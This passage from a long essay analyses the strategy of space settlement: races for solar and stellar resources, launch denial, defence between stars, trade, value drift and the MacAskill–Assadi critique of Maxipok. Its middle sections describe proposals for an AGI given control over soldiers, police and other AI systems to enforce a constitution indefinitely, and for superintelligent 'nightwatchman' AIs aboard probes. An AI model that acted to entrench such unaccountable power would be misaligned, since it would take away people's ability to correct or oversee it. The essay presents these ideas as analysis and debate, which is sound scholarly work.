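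The Sun emits about two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a thousandth of a Dyson swarm would intercept two million times as much light as Earth does. Suppose two countries each double their collectors every year, and one starts four years before the other. The leader always has 16 times as many collectors as the other, so it has about 94% of them when the two have captured all the Sun's light. If larger economies also grow faster, for example because they can pay for more research, the leader's share rises further. A head start of a few years could therefore become a lasting superiority in energy and material, although whether anyone could defend it forever is a separate question.

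This argument assumes that the contest will still be open when industry moves into space, but it may be decided by then. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and Earth receives more than 8,000 times that from the Sun. Countries could therefore grow enormously without leaving the planet, though waste heat would start to warm it well before they used all the sunlight. An economy able to outgrow every rival in space might well do so on Earth first.

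A leader's space industry would also be vulnerable at the start. It would depend on launch sites and control centres on Earth, and its collectors would be thin structures with nothing to shield them. Rivals who foresaw the leader's advantage would have several years to build their own industry, bargain or attack. The model in which the leader keeps a steady 16-to-1 advantage omits these responses.

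### Keeping others on the ground

A leader could also try to stop others from leaving Earth. Avi Parrack, a former researcher at Forethought, and his colleague Tom Davidson discussed this in a November podcast from Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* (2026). They suggest SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its large reusable rocket, is flying, and they consider whether the country could use that lead to keep its rivals out of space. They also discuss the orbital interceptors planned for Golden Dome, an American missile-defence system. If these can destroy a missile in the first minutes of flight, they could presumably destroy a rocket carrying mining equipment.

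Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. Interceptors that stopped every rocket might also stop nuclear missiles, which would give a nuclear-armed rival a strong motive to act before the interceptors were ready. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

The 99% is a projection, and China is improving quickly. According to *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chinese state recovered an orbital-class booster for the first time this summer, and the start-up LandSpace recovered one of its own within weeks. The United States now aims to enable more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. A lead in launches may matter most before factories in space can build from lunar or asteroid material. After that, a leader could keep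 growing without launching much from Earth, while latecomers would still have to get past whatever the leader had put in orbit.

Filling low orbit with debris is a cruder way to block launches. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that debris now destroys only about one launch in two million, because a rocket crosses the crowded region in about eight minutes. Accidental collisions could set off a cascade, with fragments from each collision causing more. In a bad case where launches became 500,000 times more dangerous, 78% would still get through, and the cost of a successful launch would rise by about 28%.

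Deliberate scattering could do more damage. By the formula in the note, roughly 6,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized grains would hit an unshielded rocket once on average, so only about 37% of launches would avoid being hit. Humans have left about 15,000 tonnes of objects in orbit. But the formula assumes every hit is fatal, and the note concludes that shielding could make a blockade very difficult to maintain. Grains of that size also drift back into the atmosphere, so the blockader would have to keep replacing them.

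The danger is greatest if the blockader already has a self-sustaining base beyond Earth and no longer needs to pass through low orbit. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, a summary of the note, adds that there may be much better ways to stop launches, and that militaries have probably studied them as defenses against missiles.

### Racing for unclaimed stars

If no single actor gains control of the solar system, several groups could set out for the same stars. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what would happen if nobody enforced property rights in unsettled stars, so that each star went to whoever landed first. In his model, a colony grows at an "oasis", such as a star, and then launches "seeds", most of which die on the way. The number of seeds from each colony that survive the journey is

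G = R / (C × A)

R is the resources the colony has left at launch, after providing for the launch equipment. C is the resources needed for one seed, and A is the number of seeds the colony has to launch for one to survive.

Suppose that a seed takes one unit of resources to build and one in a hundred survives. A colony that waits until it has 1,000 units founds ten new colonies. A colony that sends its seeds once it has 100 units founds only one, but it gets a head start. If colonies in a group at the front each found more than one new colony, the group could send seeds earlier or farther and advance faster without shrinking. The front therefore ends up with groups whose colonies put all their growth into speed and place an average of just one surviving seed each (G = 1).

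In the model, settlers may start with many different values, but those who hurry reach the front and pass the habit on to their descendants, so the race doesn't require anyone to enjoy it. In an earlier essay, *The Great Filter*, Hanson wrote that settlers who travel too slowly or linger too long "become outnumbered by others".

He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Settlers at the front use resources that support fast growth and ignore the rest, possibly including most starlight, because the equipment to collect it takes too long to return the resources invested in it. Those who fall behind keep their ancestors' priorities and try to catch up, so they do not build lasting civilisations. Settlement could begin on time, spread through a whole galaxy and still waste most of its resources.

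Racing can also make settlers worse off even when each of them chooses carefully. Suppose two civilisations launch at the same time towards the same 100 empty galaxies. Building a slow fleet uses resources worth two galaxies, and building a fast one uses resources worth 30. If one civilisation is faster, it takes all 100 galaxies, and if they travel at the same speed, each gets 50. Each does better with a fast fleet whatever the other builds, so both build one and gain the equivalent of 20 galaxies each, instead of the 48 each would have gained if both had gone slowly.

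| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A gains 48, B gains 48 | A loses 2, B gains 70 |
| **A goes fast** | A gains 70, B loses 2 | A gains 20, B gains 20 |

A does better with the fast fleet whatever B does. If B goes slowly, A gains 70 instead of 48, and if B goes fast, A gains 20 instead of losing 2. The same is true of B, so both go fast and gain 20, although each would gain 48 if both went slowly. The race uses up resources worth 56 galaxies. An enforceable agreement would save those resources, but each side would have to trust that the other was not secretly preparing a faster fleet.

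How much a real race would waste depends on how much energy speed requires. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right, launching a fleet at 99% of light speed takes hours of one star's output, which is negligible compared with a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. But when the first to arrive takes everything, each racer gains by going slightly faster than the other. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times the energy and shortens the trip by less than 1%, but a racer who would otherwise lose a galaxy has reason to do it. The racers could keep increasing their speed until dust destroyed too many probes or the resources they spent came close to the value of the galaxy.

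Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that the selection in Hanson's model would have time to work. Hanson assumes many short hops, with each colony launching the next, so that small differences in speed build up over many generations. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes fly straight to their targets, with as few as two steps between the home civilisation and its most distant colony, which leaves little opportunity for values to drift towards haste. But *Space races*, a later paper from the same institute in Oxford, points out that this plan was not designed for maximum speed, and that competition within the expanding civilisation might lead it to choose a different strategy.

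Another objection came from Wei Dai, who suggested that only the borders between rival regions would face pressure for speed, so their interiors might survive relatively untouched. In a 1998 email, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long but accepted that finding out would require a model. His paper also leaves open what slower waves of settlers might do with the resources the first wave ignored.

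Ten years later, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but on larger scales they mostly compete. A single power that controlled the solar system could prevent a race between groups from Earth, but it would still have reasons to claim galaxies quickly. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that some groups would try to escape at speeds nobody could match, and that the surest way to stop them would be to reach the galaxies first. The power might send "police probes" to most of the reachable universe even if it had no use for the galaxies itself. Fear of other civilisations could have the same effect, since each would know that the others might be reasoning the same way.

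## How early settlement could fix whose values last

A race for the stars would have lasting effects only if the winners could keep what they claimed. If the first settlers at each star held it for good, and neither they nor their heirs ever changed their aims, the values of whoever led the first wave would decide how civilisation used the stars until the last one burnt out. Four conditions would have to hold:

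1. Some groups reach star systems before others do.
2. A settled system costs much less to defend than to conquer.
3. No later invention makes conquest cheap.
4. The holders, or the successors they choose, keep the same aims.

If the first settlers could easily defend the stars they reached, and technology had stopped advancing, their ownership would be permanent. That would not by itself make their values permanent, because they could keep the stars for billions of years and still change their minds about what to do with them. If their aims also never changed, the use of the stars would be fixed too.

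| Condition | Assumption under which it fails | What would happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | Rivals reach the same star within a few years of each other, or aliens already live there | Settlers fight or bargain over each star |
| Cheap defence | Settlers stay in fixed, predictable places, or large groups can gang up on small ones | Stars go on changing hands |
| Settled technology | Settlement starts long before inventors run out of discoveries | A new weapon can undo the first division |
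| Unchanging aims | Settlers cannot pass on their values exactly, or choose to revise them | The same owners put the stars to other uses |

### Attack and defence at long range

Defence-dominance means that holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. On Earth, it has lasted only for limited periods. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill gives the examples of castles and trench warfare, which favoured defenders until attackers found new weapons. He considers it plausible that star systems could be defence-dominant indefinitely. That depends on physics, and there is no experience of war at such distances to draw on.

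Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recounts an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, such as Andromeda and the Milky Way. Each side controls every star in its galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent. The attacker can choose between three kinds of weapon:

- Lasers powered by a whole galaxy might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet. The defender gets no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack itself. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would do it in about a millisecond. (Wiblin's "few microseconds" does not follow from his own figures.) But the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit after that long. Habitats that change course at random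 do not.
- Missiles travelling close to light speed can steer towards a moving target. They are slower than light, though, and a defender who saw a launch at 90% of light speed would have about 280,000 years to prepare. The defender does not have to destroy a missile, only to push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it.
- Invasion ships have to brake, and their exhaust would give them away for thousands of years. They would then face an enemy with all its industry close at hand.

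Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it. This holds only once a civilisation has dispersed into billions of moving habitats, because new settlers clustered around a star would be easy to hit.

The defender's advantage grows with distance, so it should be smaller between neighbouring stars than between galaxies. In a rough calculation, a habitat changes its speed by 10 metres per second just after the attacker last sees it. In the five million years before a beam from Andromeda arrives, the habitat drifts a sixth of a light year. If the attacker spreads the 10³⁵ watts over the whole area where the habitat might be, the habitat receives about nine times the sunlight that falls on Earth. Between stars 10 light years apart, the habitat has only 20 years to drift and moves about 6 million kilometres. A beam with the power of a single Sun, spread over that smaller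 area, would be about 2,000 times as bright as sunlight on Earth. To make this beam as faint as the one from Andromeda, the habitat would have to change its speed by about 150 metres per second. On these figures, defence between stars looks harder than defence between galaxies, but still possible.

Solar collectors cannot drift far from their star, but a full swarm is a very large target. If an attacker with an identical star spread that star's entire output evenly across the swarm, each collector would receive about four times its normal sunlight. The attacker would do better to concentrate on collectors whose positions it could predict, and defenders could move those collectors in response.

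A post on the EA Forum, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, divides the life of a settled star system into periods that differ in how easy the system is to defend. The first arrivals would probably have a lead of only a few years over the next group, which is too short to build defences. Fights between spacecraft favour the attacker, so the outcome would depend on the size of each force. After perhaps 20 years the settlers could have a basic swarm of collectors around their star. By the post's estimate, they could then hold out using about a fifth as much energy as an attacker, or possibly as little as a twentieth. Much later, settlers could extract the hydrogen from their star, spread it out and live anywhere.

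The post presents these ratios as opinion and supports them with reasons similar to Millidge's. An attacker 100 light years away would not learn whether a strike had worked until a century after it landed, and the defender could rebuild in the meantime. Clouds of debris around a system could absorb the first part of an attack and warn the defender of the rest. The attacker would also have to occupy the system, and surviving defenders might be waiting in ships outside it.

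If the 1 to 5 ratio is right, it would not protect small owners for long. An alliance of six similar systems could use more than five times the resources of any one system and take its neighbours one by one. At 1 to 20, the alliance would need 21 systems. There are thousands of stars within 100 light years of the Sun, so alliances of that size are easy to imagine. A division of the stars would therefore be permanent only if defenders had a much larger advantage or small owners reliably came to each other's aid.

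### Inventions after the first landing

A new discovery could also remove a defender's advantage. MacAskill answers that no new weapon could overturn the balance after technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which civilisation has invented essentially everything it ever will. He adds that discovery would slow as fewer inventions remained, so technology might become fairly stable long before then.

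The early settlers of nearby stars would be the most exposed to new weapons, since they would probably arrive before technology had matured. Settlers of other galaxies would be less exposed. A probe travelling to Andromeda at 99% of light speed arrives about 25,000 years after a light signal sent at the same time, so engineers at home could keep inventing for that long after launch and radio their designs ahead in time for the probe's landing. MacAskill suggests that probes could carry small robots able to build radio telescopes to receive such instructions.

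At technological maturity, the balance between attack and defence would stop changing, but it could then favour the attacker. Millidge's analysis assumes known physics, without faster-than-light travel or other surprises. A civilisation that had discovered everything might know of weapons that no one today can analyse.

### Why trade would not undo the first division

If defending star systems takes few resources and technology has stopped advancing, the way people first divide the stars matters a great deal. MacAskill accepts that owners might later sell or give away some systems, but argues that the starting distribution would still strongly influence the final one.

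A simple example, which is not in his essay, shows the reason. Suppose that group A holds 90 star systems and group B holds 10, all of them remote. A doesn't care where its systems are, while B values a nearby system twice as much as a remote one. B gives A nine remote systems in exchange for six nearby ones. B now has only seven systems, but it values them as much as 13 remote ones. Both groups have gained, and A now holds 93 systems. Trade moves each star to whoever offers the most for it, and people with few stars have little to offer. Only a large gift, or a change in what the owners want, would greatly alter the shares.

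Distance makes trade even harder. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda, who each agree to spend resources on what the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. Owners who are far apart would therefore miss many mutually beneficial trades, and more of them would be left with whatever they started with.

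MacAskill considers three methods for making the first division. To see whom each method would favour, suppose three groups are dividing 100 star systems. The Launchers have 80% of the spacecraft, 30% of the wealth and 5% of the population. The Financiers have 10% of the spacecraft, 60% of the wealth and 15% of the population. The Majority has 10% of the spacecraft, 10% of the wealth and 80% of the population.

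| Starting rule | Launchers | Financiers | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finders keepers | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Auction, if all bid the same share of their wealth | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| A principled allocation, here an equal share per person | 5 | 15 | 80 |

A finders-keepers rule favours whoever is most powerful when settlement begins. It also rewards haste, so the race that Hanson modelled could end with the stars controlled by people who care mainly about acquiring more of them. *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes such people as having "locust" values.

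An auction of cosmic resources would favour the people who are richest on the day of the sale. Because the assets last for billions of years, buyers could make a temporary fortune permanent. Whoever received the proceeds would also gain, though money spent on Earth would soon be worth little compared with the output of a star.

The third rule favours whoever the chosen principle counts. Equal shares per person would help populous countries, and if digital people counted, a group could enlarge its share by copying itself before the count. MacAskill warns that a principled procedure could still turn out badly if the principle was misguided. Under all three rules, advantages people happen to have in a particular decade could determine who holds each share of the galaxy for as long as its stars last.

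### How holders could keep their aims

Owners who keep their stars might still come to want different things. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out what it would take to prevent this in *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper that MacAskill relies on. By their definition, global value lock-in happens at a particular time if two things are true:

- Before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values.
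- After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside that set.

On this definition, a civilisation could go through endless cycles of reform and reaction and still have locked-in values, as long as the cycles stayed within a narrow range. Values could also be locked in when people disagree. If a hundred groups divided the galaxy and each kept its own religion for ever, the number of possible futures would still have fallen sharply.

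Rulers have always struggled to fix values because they die, their heirs disagree with them, and officials reinterpret their orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work that people can, would remove these obstacles. As MacAskill retells the argument, a dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution would do four things:

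1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI enough control over soldiers, police and other AI systems to do so.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Regularly restart the original copy and have it check that the working versions, which go on learning, have not drifted from their goal.

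The original copy would work like a supreme court made up of the people who drafted the constitution. The method does not require a world government. MacAskill thinks a single country could use it at home, and two countries could use it to bind each other to a treaty if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do. A space colony could also use it, since the enforcer is software and a probe could carry it.

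He adds several ways people could make their values last. They might stop ageing or copy their minds into computers, and so hold power indefinitely. They might design their successors to share their views. They might even edit their own minds, so that a believer, for example, could no longer doubt. A regime whose citizens were designed to share its views would not need to spy on them, because nobody would want to rebel.

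A group could fix its values for a billion years even if it lacked the power to do so at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure itself for only ten years but uses that time to develop the means to stay in power for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether the process could go on indefinitely depends on how quickly it becomes safer. Suppose each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and has a 10% chance of failing. After 20 stages, about ten million years, the government has a 12% chance of still being in power, and the chance keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves with every stage, the government has about an 81% chance of never failing. Early rulers would therefore need each stage to be much safer than the last, and they might expect roughly that as AI improves and unsettling inventions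 become rarer. MacAskill thinks it possible that the American founders have already begun such a chain, if the United States leads in advanced AI and builds its liberal principles into the institutions that follow.

### Hanson's doubts

Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but people keep altering it, and it gradually stops working properly. Hanson also sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part that stayed fixed while the rest learned.

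Storing exact copies of an AI could help keep its values fixed. Backups can keep a program identical for as long as someone maintains them, and firms and cities have nothing similar. But identical software can still behave in new ways in new circumstances. An AI that enforces a rule about "persons" may one day meet beings that its makers never imagined, and even the original copy would have to decide whether the rule covers them. Lock-in could still last if the AI's answers stayed within a narrow range, although the people who wrote the rule might not recognise the result.

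Hanson also thinks that MacAskill mixes up two routes to lasting values. In one, a power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation. In the other, competition between many groups eventually makes the fittest values the most common. Which values last depends on who acts first only in the case of a takeover. If competition favours the same values in the long run whoever settles the stars, early choices don't determine the future, even though it is predictable.

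A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, raised the related objection that natural selection should act on undying powers with conflicting values just as it acts on living things. But selection needs some groups to grow at the expense of others. While stars remain unclaimed, faster groups do grow, which is why a race could change settlers' values. Once every star has an owner and conquest would use more resources than it gains, an owner can be inefficient or eccentric for billions of years without losing anything to its neighbours. Selection could therefore be strongest during settlement and then nearly stop, which would preserve whatever values the race had favoured.

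Hanson notes that even a power that ruled all of Earth's descendants would meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its rule would eventually end. But if defending a galaxy against another takes as few resources as Millidge believes, the aliens would stop the power's expansion without ending its rule. Even if its rule did end then, a billion years is long enough to matter to anyone who cares what happens to the stars.

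MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to limit competition between values while people deliberate. Hanson considers such attempts to prevent lock-in more dangerous than competition. He argues that values would converge much faster under central powers of that kind, and says MacAskill overlooks this risk. MacAskill does acknowledge a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to avoid locking in everything else.

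### Colonies that cannot report home

A single government could not keep settlements loyal by watching them, because the expansion of the universe would eventually cut most of them off. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the radius of the affectable universe, which he puts at 16.6 billion light years, as a budget. A probe's journey uses up part of the budget, and each message between the colony and home uses up more. If settlers spread at a fraction v of light speed, the share of the final volume in which a new colony and its home galaxy can exchange at least n messages in turn, starting with the colony's, is

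1 / (1 + vn)³

The formula gives these shares:

| Speed of expansion | Colonies that can never signal home | Colonies that can signal but get no reply | Colonies that can get a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| 26% | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| 50% | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| Close to light speed | 87.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% |

Olson compares settling the regions that can never signal home to settling the inside of a black hole. Closer colonies can communicate with home for longer. Colonies in NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, about 6 million light years away, could exchange some 2,770 messages with the Milky Way. Those in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, could exchange about 70. Colonies within the Local Group face no such limit.

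People in the home galaxy could still send messages to many colonies whose replies would never reach them. By a rough calculation, instructions sent at any time in the next eight billion years would reach a colony at a comoving distance of 10 billion light years. But the senders would never learn whether anyone obeyed, and they could not send a force to punish disobedience. The means of any lasting control over distant colonies would therefore have to be sent with the first probe.

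*A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes sending a superintelligent AI on each probe. The AI would stay stronger than anyone in the colony and prevent a short list of grave wrongs, such as seizing other people's stars or creating suffering on a vast scale. It would also stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of itself. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which does little more than protect people and property and enforce contracts.

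Such guardians would make the starting distribution permanent even where conquest took few resources, because they would stop conquerors from setting out. Forethought calls the proposal a lock-in event. It acknowledges that a fault shared by every copy of the AI could be disastrous, while varied designs would raise the chance that one of them was flawed. It would probably oppose the idea unless engineers could guarantee that the AI enforced nothing beyond the agreed rules.

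Olson's limit also protects whoever owns a remote galaxy. Once the expansion of the universe has carried groups of galaxies far enough apart, no fleet can cross from one group to another, so the owners of each group are safe from the rest whatever weapons they have. Signals cannot cross either, so the owners can no longer agree on a common policy, and the division of galaxies between them becomes permanent.

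The limit affects who would want to settle those regions. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet but gathered resources across the cosmos to protect it. Olson points out that colonies which can never send anything back, not even information, would be worthless to it. Settlement would continue past that limit only if the settlers valued the new colonies for their own sake, or if the settlers of each galaxy had their own reasons to settle the next. In the second case, settlement would continue even if values changed at every step.

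### What drift does to lock-in

Settlements cut off from one another might slowly come to value different things. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* predicts this and concludes that a galaxy with many competing settlers basically rules out lock-in. But there, lock-in means one actor controlling the whole future. A lasting division of the future among many owners would still be lock-in in MacAskill's sense. Drift in values might loosen that division or make it random, depending on how the drift works.

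Consider a galaxy in which every settlement holds either values A or values B. At first 90% hold A, and each year every settlement has one chance in a million of switching. After t years, the expected share that holds A is

0.5 + 0.4 × e^(−2t / 1,000,000)

The share of settlements holding the first settlers' majority values is 83% after 100,000 years, 55% after a million and almost exactly 50% after ten million. By then, drift has undone their influence. The outcome for the galaxy as a whole is still predictable, because with billions of settlements switching independently, the final share is very close to half. If settlements switched from B to A three times as often as from A to B, A's share would settle at 75%, whatever it was at the start.

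Suppose instead that a single authority governed the galaxy, so that all the settlements switched together. After ten million years the whole galaxy would hold either A or B, with about even odds. Here drift does make the outcome random, and central government makes each change of mind matter more.

Drift can also end in lock-in. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. If every drifting settlement has a one-in-a-million chance each year of adopting values that it then protects from change, 63% will have done so after a million years and more than 99% after five million. The first settlers would have had some influence on each settlement's starting values, but chance would have decided much of the rest. Drift would keep the future open only if it continued even after settlements gained the means to stop it.

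The first settlers would keep most of their influence only if values drifted extraordinarily slowly. In the example with equal switching, keeping A's share above 80% for ten billion years requires each settlement to have less than one chance in 70 billion per year of changing its values. No human institution has come close to that stability. An AI that checks itself against its original might achieve it, if Hanson is wrong about how such systems age.

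## Whether shaping settlement can matter as much as preventing extinction

If the first settlers' values could last for billions of years, changing who settles the stars, or on what terms, might do as much good as preventing extinction. Bostrom compared catastrophe only with delay when he ranked safety above speed, so his ranking does not cover this possibility. He thought the ranking supported Maxipok, his rule of thumb that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

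The philosopher Nick Beckstead proposed an adjustment to the argument in 2013. Saving a child's life benefits the child directly and may slightly speed up the development of the child's country. Some acts also change where development leads, which Beckstead called trajectory changes. Edison mostly sped things up, because someone else would have invented the light bulb later if he had not. Writing the US Constitution was more like a trajectory change, because the men who wrote it could easily have written a different one, and their text is now hard to amend.

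Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change. Later writers often use the term more narrowly. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the EA Forum, excludes preventing existential catastrophe and applies the term only to other improvements, which must be "sticky". The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates shaping settlement from preventing extinction.

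A trajectory change can affect a much larger share of the future than a delay does. On Ord's figures, if settled space were 5% worse for as long as it lasted, the loss would be as great as from a delay of more than 200 million years. By Bostrom's reasoning, then, lasting improvements matter more than speed, as safety does, but this doesn't establish which of the two matters more.

Beckstead agreed that preventing extinction would be better than making the future a millionth better. But he pointed out that the size of a problem is only weak evidence about where effort does the most good. The tiny improvement would still be the better project if it took less than a millionth of the work. In the discussion of his essay, he gave an example similar to an auction of the stars, in which early shares depend on wealth. If those who would use the resources well are poor, less of the total goes to good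 uses, and the future is permanently worse by some fraction.

### Survival odds and the value of surviving

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, turns this adjustment into a direct argument against Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi split the expected value that an action x adds into two parts:

ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action x.
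- Pb is the same probability under the baseline, in which the person wastes the time or money.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if someone takes action x and no catastrophe happens.
- Kb is the expected value of the future under the baseline if no catastrophe happens.

All values are measured relative to a catastrophe, which has a value of zero. The first term, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the gain from a higher chance of survival, which the paper calls existential impact. The second, Px(Kx − Kb), is the gain from a better future if we survive, which it calls trajectory impact. Their sum, PxKx − PbKb, is the difference in expected value between acting and not acting.

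MacAskill and Assadi test Maxipok on a hypothetical choice in which advanced bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone, with a 1% chance that one of them does so this century. A strong world government would cut that chance to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% worse at every later time.

If the surviving future is worth 100 without the government, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 100 and Kx is 95:

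- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5
- Total: −4

Forming the government raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 99% to 100% but makes the future 5% worse. In expectation, this loses 4% of the value of a surviving future. Someone who followed Maxipok would form it anyway, because a future that is 5% worse still avoids catastrophe.

The government would be worth forming if it made the future less than 1% worse, or if the risk it removed were above 5%. Unrelated dangers do not change the conclusion. With a separate 20% chance of catastrophe, both terms would shrink by a fifth and the total would still be negative, at −3.2.

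The example depends much more on the loss being permanent. If the future lasts a billion years, with the same value each year, and people reform the government after a million years, the loss is 0.005% of the future's value. Removing a 1% risk of extinction is then worth 200 times as much as preventing that loss.

### Whether futures are all or nothing

Maxipok would be safe to follow if cases like this one could not arise. The belief that they can't arise comes, according to MacAskill and Assadi, from an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under this assumption, possible futures fall into two clusters, one worth almost nothing and one worth a great deal, with very few in between, and no action can move the future outside these clusters.

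Suppose every possible future is worth either 0 to 2 or 98 to 100. Moving the future within one of these clusters gains at most 2, while moving it from the bad cluster to the good one gains at least 96. Almost all the value anyone could add would then come from making the good cluster more likely. This conclusion also assumes that people can change the odds, which MacAskill and Assadi do not dispute.

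They replace Maxipok with the more precise, testable claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall gain would have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible gain from reducing that risk.

In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom suggested that likely futures may fall into two clusters, very good and very bad. He wrote that existential risk is a more useful concept the more sharply futures divide in this way. If they vary continuously, the calculation is more complicated. He added that many sufficiently good civilisations might "over time asymptote to the optimal track", getting closer and closer to the best possible course.

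### Convergence on good values

Bostrom suggests that a civilisation which is good enough will keep improving. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures whatever comes close enough. On their reading, a society good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible would go on to achieve, say, 90%.

They object that nothing guarantees such improvement. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or he might avoid moral arguments because they could change his mind. Evolutionary pressure wouldn't force him to improve, since he would have no rivals.

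A better argument for convergence starts from what very rich people would buy. Suppose that someone's satisfaction is

ln(x) + y/1,000

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. The benefit of spending another unit on herself falls as x grows, and once x reaches 1,000 she does better to spend the rest on doing good. With 1,500 units she gives away a third. With a billion units she still keeps only 1,000 and gives away 99.9999%. If future people are immensely rich, even a weak wish to do good could direct nearly all the resources of space.

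But people whose wishes never run out may not want what is good. Someone might want to own as many galaxies as possible, the way a collector wants stamps. Competition for status could absorb any amount of wealth, because each competitor is satisfied only by being the richest, and only one can be. People who sincerely want to do good might also be wrong about what is good, and use galaxies to build monuments to a god.

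A reader of *Against Maxipok*, the paper's summary on the EA Forum, replied that people who want to do whatever turns out to be right would tend to reach similar judgements, because each would be unsure which moral theory is correct and they would pool what they know. The reader accepted that this would not work for people with fixed causes, such as one who wants to help chickens and one who wants to help cows. The mathematical results behind the idea also assume that everyone starts from the same prior probabilities, and people with different moral upbringings probably would not. People could also agree on a mistaken view.

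In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think it unlikely that most powerful people will both understand what is good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. But they do not conclude that the future will be worth almost nothing. They point out that few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. A minority who cared about the good might also get much of what they wanted by bargaining with everyone else, unless others extracted concessions by threatening to do something terrible.

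### If the best uses are far better than the rest

Dichotomy could hold without moral agreement if the best use of resources were vastly better than almost any other likely use. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from given resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per joule. MacAskill and Assadi test the claim that other worthwhile uses produce on average less than a thousandth as much value per unit as the best ones. If that is true, a civilisation that made something else would be worth almost nothing compared with one that made valorium.

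Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but that is a bad reason to accept this claim, because it reveals little about which arrangements people are likely to choose. Similarly, car factories produce working cars even though nearly all possible arrangements of metal would not work as cars.

Evidence from human experience is mixed on how intense pleasure can become. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people perceive light, sound and weight on a roughly logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. If pleasure works this way, extreme pleasures would be hard to produce. Both could be true if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience but some kinds, such as love, far exceed others.

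MacAskill and Assadi also describe a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble. The gamble gives you a 99.9% chance of ten years that feel neither good nor bad and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience. Anyone who simply maximises expected well-being should take the gamble if the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than the best human ones. Most people would probably refuse, which counts against the claim that such an experience is possible, though they might be unable to imagine it. Humans did not evolve to be happy, so beings designed for happiness might have better experiences than any human has had.

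MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, which seems right given this evidence. They also consider whether people should act as though the claim were true, since it might be and the stakes would be far higher if it were. But the same reasoning gives even more weight to more extreme versions of the claim. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the best use being 1,000 times better than an ordinary one, 1% to its being 100,000 times better, 0.1% to its being 10 million times better, and so on. These possibilities contribute 100, then 1,000, then 10,000 to the expected value, so the total grows without limit.

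Without that reasoning, uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Someone who thinks it equally likely that futures fall into two clusters and that they spread evenly from 0 to 100 should assign a 30% chance to the future being worth between 20 and 80.

### Dividing the stars between good and bad uses

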